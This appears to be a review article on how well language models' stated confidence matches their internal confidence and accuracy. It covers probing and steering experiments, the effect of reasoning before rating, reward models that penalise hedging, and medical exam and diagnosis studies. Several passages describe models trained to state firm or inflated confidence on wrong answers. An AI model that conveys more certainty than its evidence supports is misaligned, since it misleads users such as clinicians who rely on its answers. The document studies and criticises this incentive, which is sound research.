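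In classification, the correlation between expressed and internal confidence averaged 0.135 across single answers. At that level, one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. But when Zhang and colleagues first averaged both quantities for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.483.

Averages can agree when single answers do not, because averaging removes the differences within each group and keeps those between groups. Suppose that a model gives these four answers on an easy task and four on a hard one:

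| Task | Internal confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.85, 0.95, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Hard | 0.55, 0.65, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 |

Within each task, stated and internal confidence have zero correlation, so stated confidence doesn't help identify the answers with higher internal confidence. But both are higher on average for the easy task (0.90 stated, 0.85 internal) than for the hard one (0.60 stated, 0.65 internal).

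In Zhang and colleagues' data, instruction-tuned models tended to have higher averages than base models on both measures, so combining the two types produced a correlation between the averages. Within each type, the correlation was 0.26 for base models and −0.005 for instruction-tuned models.

Averaging also hides mismatches between decisiveness and confidence in the reasoning traces. In the court-opinion example, average decisiveness and average RCC confidence differ by 0.16, which would give a faithfulness of 0.84. The actual score is 0.75 because some steps were too firm and others too hesitant, and these errors partly cancel in the averages.

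A model can report its confidence accurately and still show a low correlation between stated and internal confidence across single answers. Instruction-tuned models often had option probabilities close to 1 and also tended to state high scores. The two numbers can then be close while varying too little to produce a clear correlation.

A high correlation between stated and internal confidence does not show that the confidence is justified. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, models were often wrong, yet their stated scores followed their internal probabilities unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both the scores and the probabilities may have reflected how familiar the names looked.

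## Why a model's words separate from its internal confidence

A model's wording follows its internal confidence only loosely. Researchers have looked for causes inside the network, in the reasoning before an answer, in post-training, and in how tests are scored. The best-supported explanation is that post-training rewards firm wording, because human raters give hedged answers lower scores, as do the reward models trained on their choices.

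### Directions in a model's activations

The probes described earlier learn a weight for each activation. Researchers call these weights a direction and compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for directions representing accuracy and stated confidence in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers when a model answered each question 50 times. For stated confidence, a separate prompt asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 100, without solving it. In Qwen2.5 7B, one probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.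 But the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has information about how likely it is to be right but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

Directions at right angles can still give correlated scores, just as height and weight are separate axes on a chart but taller people tend to weigh more. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the activations still predicted stated confidence almost as well as before. They also looked for the combinations of the two sets of directions that matched best, and found correlations mostly between 0.23 and 0.36. The two signals overlap but are largely separate.

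Because the first direction tracks accuracy and not internal confidence, the result is more direct evidence about factual calibration than about faithfulness.

### Steering

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers change the activations while the model is writing, a method called steering:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations, v the direction and α the strength of the change. Miao and Ungar calculated v by asking each question with eleven different prompts, some of which urged caution. They subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from the average behind high ratings of the same question. Llama 3.1 8B normally rated its chance on mathematics problems at 45% on average. Steering raised this to 86% at α = 0.75 and lowered it to 18% at α = −0.75. A direction calculated from mathematics problems also worked on general knowledge, though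 Qwen2.5 7B responded weakly, moving only between 53% and 64% on trivia.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a similar direction for hedging. They asked three models of about the same size trivia questions and had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They calculated the direction by taking the average activations for the questions with the most doubtful answers and subtracting the average for those with the firmest. Adding this direction made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction calculated from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

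They also compared expressed doubt with semantic entropy. The two should rise together if a model's wording follows its internal confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on trivia questions, 0.38 on real search queries and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because Llama declined to answer 43% of those questions. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt but has almost no semantic entropy, since all its replies mean the same thing.

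Hedging sometimes predicted errors that semantic entropy missed. For Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, expressed doubt predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy. So when a model's wording and its semantic entropy disagree, the wording may be the better guide to whether the answer is correct.

Steering can show that a direction changes a model's wording, but not that the direction caused the original mismatch. Researchers also need to compare steering with arbitrary changes to the activations. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares a direction for ambiguity with 20 random directions in Llama 3.3 70B. Steering with the ambiguity direction worked better than steering with most of the random ones in some settings, but not consistently. In a separate experiment, even training with random directions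 improved calibration over the original model. Random disturbance probably doesn't explain the large shifts up and down that Miao and Ungar found, but it could explain a modest fall in calibration error.

### When a model forms its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked. They showed Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, trivia questions with its own earlier answers, then asked it to rate its confidence. The activations at the line break right after the answer already predicted the rating, although the request came later in the prompt.

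To check that these activations influenced the rating, the researchers copied them from a question Gemma had rated low into one it had rated high. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activations between two questions with similar ratings had a smaller effect, so the drop came from the confidence the activations represented and not just from replacing them.

Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in the confidence ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on the rating. Stated confidence therefore seems to come largely from a separate assessment of the finished answer, which would explain why it can disagree with token probability.

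These results are more favourable to stated confidence than Miao and Ungar's. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12, so they contained information about correctness. Study design may explain much of the difference. Gemma rated an answer it could see, whereas the models in Miao and Ungar's study rated their chance of solving a problem they had not attempted. Gemma is also more than three times larger than those models.

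A confidence rating based on a real assessment can still be too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that raise the rating in two models with 3 billion parameters. They chose cases in which a model was confident in its own wrong answer but became less confident when they replaced that answer with the right one. They measured the preference for high ratings as the average logit of numbers such as 80 and 90 minus the average logit of numbers such as 10 and 20. Removing 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of this preference.

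The researchers then replaced the output of the ten most important components with a fixed average. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.295 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's improvement may come mostly from stating lower confidence on every answer. Its Brier score after the change was 0.161, almost the same as the 0.160 that a model would get by answering 20% of questions correctly and always stating 20% confidence. Moderate steering left a larger ECE (0.063) but gave a better Brier score (0.146). The experiment is good evidence that a small part of these networks inflates stated confidence, but weaker evidence that replacing its output helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

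### Reasoning before stating confidence

Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect", in which solving a problem disturbs the confidence the model states. They compared the prompt that asked only for a rating with one that asked for both a rating and a solution. For this test, they calculated the accuracy direction by subtracting the average activations on low-accuracy questions from the average on high-accuracy questions, and calculated the confidence direction in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 with the rating-only prompt, but as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt.

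The combined prompt told the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, so the model gave its rating before doing any reasoning. The researchers recorded the activations before it had written anything. The result suggests that a request to solve the problem changes how the model represents confidence, but it does not show that reasoning makes the rating worse. The evidence is the angle between directions, not a comparison of calibration error under the two prompts. The researchers also found that steering confidence under the combined prompt reduced accuracy, which is a good reason to ask for the rating separately when steering.

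In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and controlled how much it reasoned before giving its answer and confidence. If the model stopped early, the program added "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from only 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning.

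Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so the model may have been rating easier decisions. The factual questions give a cleaner comparison, because about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers without reasoning, used a similar number of tokens and reached 0.89. Even with reasoning, the model remained overconfident across the full set of questions, and its stated confidence in wrong answers averaged about 80%.

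*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base, using six sets of questions. Each model solved the problem, considered how sure it was, and then chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version, although their accuracy was almost the same (73% and 72%).

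The count of 33 may be wrong, because the published tables give identical figures on every measure for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. The other models still support the conclusion.

| Study | When the model states its confidence | What the study measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Before solving the problem | Angle between directions | Directions for confidence and accuracy become opposed |
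| Podolak and Verma | After reasoning | AUROC | Rises from 0.56 to 0.80 |
| Yoon and colleagues | After reasoning | ECE, Brier score and AUROC | All improve in 33 of 36 comparisons |

The order of the steps probably explains most of the apparent conflict. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model the same questions with the steps in each order and comparing the calibration of its ratings.

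The kind of reasoning also affects calibration. Yoon and colleagues edited one model's reasoning and asked it for a new answer and confidence rating. When they removed the passages in which it considered alternatives or went back over its work, ECE on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the passage about its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing hedges such as "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but also raised AUROC, because the model then rated almost all its answers either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 65% were usually wrong.

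Ordinary models did not become steadily better calibrated as their step-by-step explanations went on, but they did improve when the prompt contained three examples of a reasoning model exploring alternatives. For example, GLM-4's expected calibration error on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing reasoning models to continue for longer did not reliably improve their calibration further.

Podolak and Verma think that reasoning helps because it brings out competing answers, as repeated sampling does. They found that a separate model could predict the first model's confidence fairly well from the reasoning text, and they conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report until it has explored the alternatives. That conclusion is too strong, because Kumaran and colleagues found a hidden confidence signal in Gemma without any written reasoning, and the DeepSeek model's own AUROC of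 0.66 on factual questions was already better than chance. Reasoning more plausibly adds to a weak signal or makes it easier to report.

These results concern the final rating, so they are compatible with the earlier finding that hesitant phrases within a reasoning trace do not reliably match internal confidence. Doubtful remarks can together help a model choose a sensible final rating even if each one is a poor indicator of the model's confidence in the step it accompanies.

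### What raters and reward models prefer

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave an early sign that post-training affects a model's confidence. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's option probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. These results measure internal confidence, so they cannot explain why a model writes "certainly".

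The better evidence about wording comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of post-training. People choose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If people prefer a confident tone, the language model can learn it through the reward model.

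*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. People also disliked hedges, but they showed no preference for added certainty. So the pressure seems to be towards plain assertion, which sounds confident without words such as "definitely".

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers attached different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

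More recent reward models have the same bias against hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a public ranking at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and compared the scores. A good reward model should score a firm correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a firm wrong answer. All five instead tended to score a firm wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

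Such scores discourage honest hedging. Suppose, for example, that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and hedging lowers the score by 0.2 in either case. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 if it answers firmly and 0.1 if it hedges. It does best never to hedge, however unsure it is. If hedging instead lowered the score of a correct answer by 0.2 and raised the score of a wrong one by 0.2, the same model's expected score from hedging would be 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. It would then score better on average by hedging whenever its chance of being right was below 50%.

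Raters may also reward errors that are stated assertively because they fail to notice them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research by Hosking and colleagues in which people were less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive text.

The evidence for the preference is strong, since researchers found it in both human choices and several reward models, but there is less direct evidence that it causes the wording of finished models. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models trained with human feedback used more phrases of certainty than hedges, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite. A reward that discouraged hedging would explain this result, but the models may also have differed in other ways. Training methods that change the reward, discussed later, test the connection more directly.

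### Does instruction tuning make stated confidence worse?

Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models seem to conflict on whether tuning improves the calibration of stated confidence. In the 30-model study described above, Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in base models. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 models on exam questions in seven languages and found that tuning generally improved the calibration of stated confidence. Tuning worsened the calibration of internal confidence, measured by option probabilities and repeated samples, though both measures became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

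The difference in prompts could matter. Zhang and colleagues gave base models two worked examples of an answer with a confidence score, but gave instruction-tuned models only an instruction about the format. The numerical prompt that Terranova and colleagues show contains no examples. A base model has not learned to follow formatting instructions, so without examples it may continue the text with an almost arbitrary number. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement after tuning to the need to follow instructions and produce structured output.

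Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, help explain the conflict. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct. Tuning raised average stated confidence in all nine comparisons, but the ECE of stated confidence improved in six and worsened in three. The table shows three of the comparisons.

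| Model and questions | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school science | Base | 82% | 49% | 0.330 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 82% | 90% | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic subjects | Base | 64% | 48% | 0.166 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 68% | 92% | 0.237 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | Base | 57% | 48% | 0.249 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 69% | 92% | 0.276 |

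On school science questions, the base version of Llama's confidence was 33 percentage points below its accuracy, and the tuned version's was 8 points above, so expected calibration error (ECE) improved. On the harder academic questions, tuning moved confidence from 16 points below accuracy to 23 points above, so ECE got worse. ECE can therefore improve or worsen even when tuning always shifts confidence in the same direction.

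The same process could account for the other two studies. Zhang and colleagues report that their smaller base models mostly rated themselves 8 or 10 out of 10, so raising those ratings further would tend to add to the error. Terranova and colleagues found some stated confidences below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options, so raising them could reduce the error. Confirming this explanation would require a test with matched prompts. For now, there is much stronger evidence that instruction tuning raises stated confidence than that it always makes that confidence less calibrated.

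Tuning affects internal confidence more consistently. Proskurina and colleagues found that it increased the expected calibration error of option probabilities in all nine comparisons. For Mistral 7B on academic subjects, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.223. The probabilities became more concentrated on one option without a matching gain in accuracy, much as in GPT-4.

Stated and internal confidence both tend to rise with tuning, so the distance between them need not grow much. Zhang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.271 in instruction-tuned models and 0.241 in base models, a statistically significant but small difference. In these comparisons, tuning harms factual calibration much more than faithfulness.

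Steering experiments suggest that models can still state low confidence after instruction tuning. Miao and Ungar took confidence directions from base models and used them to steer the instruction-tuned versions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally stated an average confidence of 88%, but steering could lower this to 11% or raise it to 96%. The tuned model seems to keep much of the base model's internal scale for stated confidence while mostly using the upper end.

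### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests encourage models to guess. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

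A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs k points, the expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

p − k(1 − p)

If a wrong answer loses one point and the model's answer has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, the expected score for answering is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better. In general, with a penalty of k points, answering is better than abstaining only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test instructions so that a model can decide when to answer.

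The marking scheme can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 400 correctly. One model guesses on those 400 and the other abstains. If each correct answer earns a point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the guesser scores about 720 and the abstainer 600. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser scores about 440 and the abstainer still scores 600.

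The arithmetic correctly describes what a test rewards, but it doesn't show how much that reward has shaped any particular model. That depends on how much developers train on such scores or use them to choose between versions of a model. Developers can also reward abstention separately.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains firm wording. A marker who checks only the answer gives "1961" and "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" the same score. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, both versions earn an average of 0.3 points without a penalty, and −0.4 if each wrong answer loses a point. The penalty affects whether the model should answer, but not how certain it should sound when it does.

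A score can train a model's wording only if it depends on the confidence the model expresses. Under the Brier score, for example, a model that is right 60% of the time has an expected error of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.33 if it states 90%. Right-or-wrong marking scores both answers the same. If a developer combines it with a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores, training favours the firm answer.

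## Medicine: confidence scores and caveats in clinical answers

Researchers have tested the confidence of language models in medicine mostly with exam questions, which are easy to score because each has one correct option. Recent models usually answer these questions correctly and state high confidence. But their stated confidence only weakly predicts errors, and calibration gets much worse on harder material. In answers written for patients, much of the cautious wording consists of disclaimers and advice to see a doctor, neither of which shows how likely a particular claim is to be true.

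### Stated confidence on exam questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 subjects in MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions. They then showed each model every question again with its own answer, and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

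| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, which Boie and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter. The researchers calculated ECE for each subject separately and averaged the results. With only 100 answers per subject, even a perfectly calibrated model would score above zero by chance. For example, if it stated 95% on half of its answers and 85% on the rest, its average ECE would be about 0.03.

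The wording of the request may also have affected the scores. It used the word "uncertainty", although a high number meant certainty. A score of 0 meant "definitely uncertain", not "certainly wrong", so dividing the score by 100 doesn't necessarily give the probability that the answer is correct. Boie and colleagues acknowledge that models may use the scale differently, and that this may explain some of the differences in ECE.

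Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases, the subject with the highest accuracy, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, the subject with the lowest. Because ECE depends on accuracy, this threefold difference may mainly reflect how hard the questions were, which the researchers did not control for. They suggest that the correct answers are more ambiguous in some subjects, which could have a large effect on ECE. If 10% of the official answers in a subject were wrong, a model that knew the true answer to every question and always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10.

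### Does an ECE of 0.10 mean one confident error in ten?

Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This doesn't follow from the definition of ECE, as four invented models show.

| Stated confidence in every answer | Correct answers | ECE | Wrong answers stated with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
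| 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 10% |

The model in the top row is underconfident and never wrong. The second is wrong most of the time but never expresses high confidence. Only the third fits the description. The last makes confident errors at the same rate as the third even though its ECE is zero, because a perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

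The interpretation holds if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence and its stated confidence is high. Under the first condition, the share of wrong answers equals the ECE plus the gap between the model's average stated confidence and 100%, so it is at least as large as the ECE. The second condition is needed for those errors to count as confident. Both conditions may roughly hold for some of the six models. But GPT-5 got only 8.9% of the questions wrong, so it could not have been confidently wrong on one in ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more errors than GPT-5 despite its slightly lower ECE. A hospital can measure the rate of confident errors directly by choosing a confidence level, such as 90%, and counting the wrong answers above it.

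### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. The study used 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The three versions of a question test the same knowledge, so the effective sample is smaller than that. The models divided 100 percentage points among the four options for each question.

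The models' stated confidence averaged 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The largest gaps were 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B and 5.4 points for GPT-4o. Both gaps were small compared with the variation among answers, since GPT-4o's confidence scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Qwen2 7B gave slightly higher confidence scores when it was wrong.

More accurate models tended to be less confident. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 86.5%, but it got only 59.1% of the questions right. GPT-4o was underconfident, averaging 63.0% confidence with 73.8% accuracy. Qwen2 72B's average confidence of 57.7% nearly equaled its accuracy of 57.8%. But its confidence averaged 58.6% on right answers and 56.5% on wrong ones, so its scores would have been little help to a doctor deciding which answers to check.

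Some of these scores may have been so moderate because the models were asked to divide 100 points. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for an answer and a single confidence score from 0 to 100. On 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the median score was between 90 and 100 for every model, including GPT-4o. The two studies also used different questions, which could also explain the difference in scores.

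Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the probability of the token for the chosen letter. In all nine models, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The table shows four of the models. For each score, the researchers found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the last two columns show how many wrong answers still scored above it.

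| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Errors above threshold, stated confidence | Errors above threshold, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 91% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 51% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 72% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 13% |

GPT-4o's answers were correct 98% of the time when their token probability was above the threshold and 66% of the time when it was below. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same questions they tested on, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

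Token probabilities ranked answers well here, but a reader could not interpret them literally as percentages. The best threshold for GPT-4 and GPT-4o was 100% after rounding, so much of the useful information lay in differences of less than one percentage point. GPT-4o's Brier score was almost the same with token probability (0.09) as with stated confidence (0.10). Bentegeac and colleagues could not test Claude or Gemini, which did not provide token probabilities at the time.

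### Longer answers and different specialties

The advantage of token probability seems to depend on the answer being a single letter. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had ten open models explain their answers to 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, with the chosen letter somewhere in the text. They calculated token probability over the whole explanation, including its routine wording, and found it a poor guide to correctness. Semantic entropy, which they calculated from the options chosen in ten repeated answers, performed best overall. They also cite earlier research on diagnosis and treatment questions in which agreement among samples did better than token probability or stated confidence but was still imperfectly calibrated.

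Even with semantic entropy, the best model depended on the measure. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the ten, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 70B was the most accurate, at about 89%, but Llama 3.1 70B, at about 85%, was better calibrated. Models with extra training on medical text did not give consistently better uncertainty estimates than general-purpose models.

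No model answered more than 35% of the speech and language pathology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, although the best models exceeded 80% in every other specialty. Such a large drop could mean that the models know little about the subject or that the questions are faulty. An average over all 11 specialties would hide this problem.

### Ultrasound images

Calibration on exam questions can be a poor guide to calibration on images. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each case had one or more images, a brief patient description and usually a difficult choice among several diagnoses. The society's subscribers, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% on these cases.

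Boie and colleagues had tested three of the same models on written exam questions. The ultrasound figures below refer to each model's first answer.

| Model | Accuracy, exam | ECE, exam | Accuracy, ultrasound | ECE, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 67.0% | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 48.9% | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 43.6% | 0.468 |

ECE roughly tripled for GPT-5 and rose more than fivefold for Claude. It would have stayed about the same if stated confidence had fallen as far as accuracy. GPT-4o's figures are consistent with it stating about 90% confidence on nearly every case. Its Brier score was 0.459, worse than the 0.246 it would have scored by stating 44% every time. The two studies used different prompts and settings, and the margins of error are wide with 94 cases (0.24 to 0.44 for Claude's ECE), but chance is unlikely to explain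 differences this large.

Han and colleagues also ran each case 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement among the answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the first stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.532). Agreement was slightly better than stated confidence for GPT-5 and slightly worse for Claude and GPT-4o. They also calculated a combined score by multiplying the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs chose an answer with 80% confidence on average, its score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.826 for Gemini and 0.767 for GPT-5.

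Some of the improvement in calibration is automatic, because multiplying two numbers below 1 always lowers the score, and an overconfident model's scores are too high. The researchers developed the score on the same 94 cases and say that it needs testing on others. Computing the score is also slow, as GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times.

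### Questions that resemble familiar cases

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions that look like standard exam cases but contain a detail that rules out the standard answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. In another, an amputated limb makes the patient's blood pressure reading unreliable, and OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

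Five physicians averaged 66% accuracy. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. These models all date from 2024 or January 2025, so their scores do not apply to current models.

Kim and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking each question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days, and comparing the agreement among the answers with their accuracy. Their result therefore concerns the models' internal confidence rather than the confidence expressed in their wording. Even the best models gave consistent answers more often than their accuracy justified, and smaller models were worse. A familiar pattern can lead a model to the same wrong answer each time.

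DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently incorrect" on 40% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, meaning that at most 4 of its 15 answers to each were right. But the other 11 or more answers could be spread over several wrong options, so the label shows that the model consistently missed the correct answer, not necessarily that it was confident in a wrong one.

### Why a token probability is not the probability of a disease

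A doctor who suspects pneumonia needs to know what share of patients with the same findings have it. Before a test, this is the pre-test probability. A test result changes it as follows:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a disease are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. The likelihood ratio is the rate of a test result in people with the disease divided by its rate in people without it. Suppose a patient has a 30% pre-test probability of pneumonia and then a positive test, which has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises them from 0.43 to 2.14, so the probability of pneumonia rises to 68%.

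Token probability measures how likely a word is to come next in a text, not how likely a diagnosis is to be correct. Suppose that 30% of patients with certain findings have pneumonia and that seven other diseases account for 10% each. A model that has learned this may give the word "pneumonia" a probability of 0.95 when asked for the most likely diagnosis. Pneumonia is the right answer to that question, but a doctor who took 0.95 as the patient's chance of having it would overestimate that chance by 65 percentage points. Agreement among samples has the same limitation, since every sample could name pneumonia. The model can convey the 30% only by stating it in its answer.

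Asking about one disease at a time avoids the competition between diagnoses but does not guarantee a useful probability. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this with the records of 660 hospital patients. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text and asked two open models whether the patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. One score was the probability of the token "yes" relative to "no". Another was the percentage chance of disease that the models stated.

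Both scores had an average AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The token score stayed between 0.323 and 0.337 for sick and healthy patients alike, so its ECE depended mainly on how common each disease was. Sepsis was present in 43% of the patients, heart rhythm problems in 16% and heart failure in 11%, so a constant score of 0.33 would give an ECE of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22 respectively. The measured ECE was 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 to 0.21 for heart rhythm problems, and 0.21 to 0.25 for heart failure. For sepsis, this uninformative score had a slightly lower ECE than a conventional statistical model trained on the patients' data (0.07 against 0.09).

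The stated percentages were unstable. For heart failure, Llama 3 70B's ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. A change that large suggests the percentage depended more on the form of the prompt than on the patient's condition. Yet the models' activations contained useful information, since a classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on them predicted sepsis almost as well as the conventional model. These were small or older models, and newer ones may do better.

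Human estimates are not a reliable standard either. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compares percentages from GPT-4, which answered each of five cases 100 times, with those of 553 clinicians. These are the median estimates for the pneumonia case:

| Stage | Reference range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
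| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |

GPT-4 and the clinicians both overestimated the chance of pneumonia at every stage. In all five cases, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before the test and after a negative result, partly because its answers varied less. A model's stated percentage can therefore be more accurate than a typical clinician's estimate and still be far too high.

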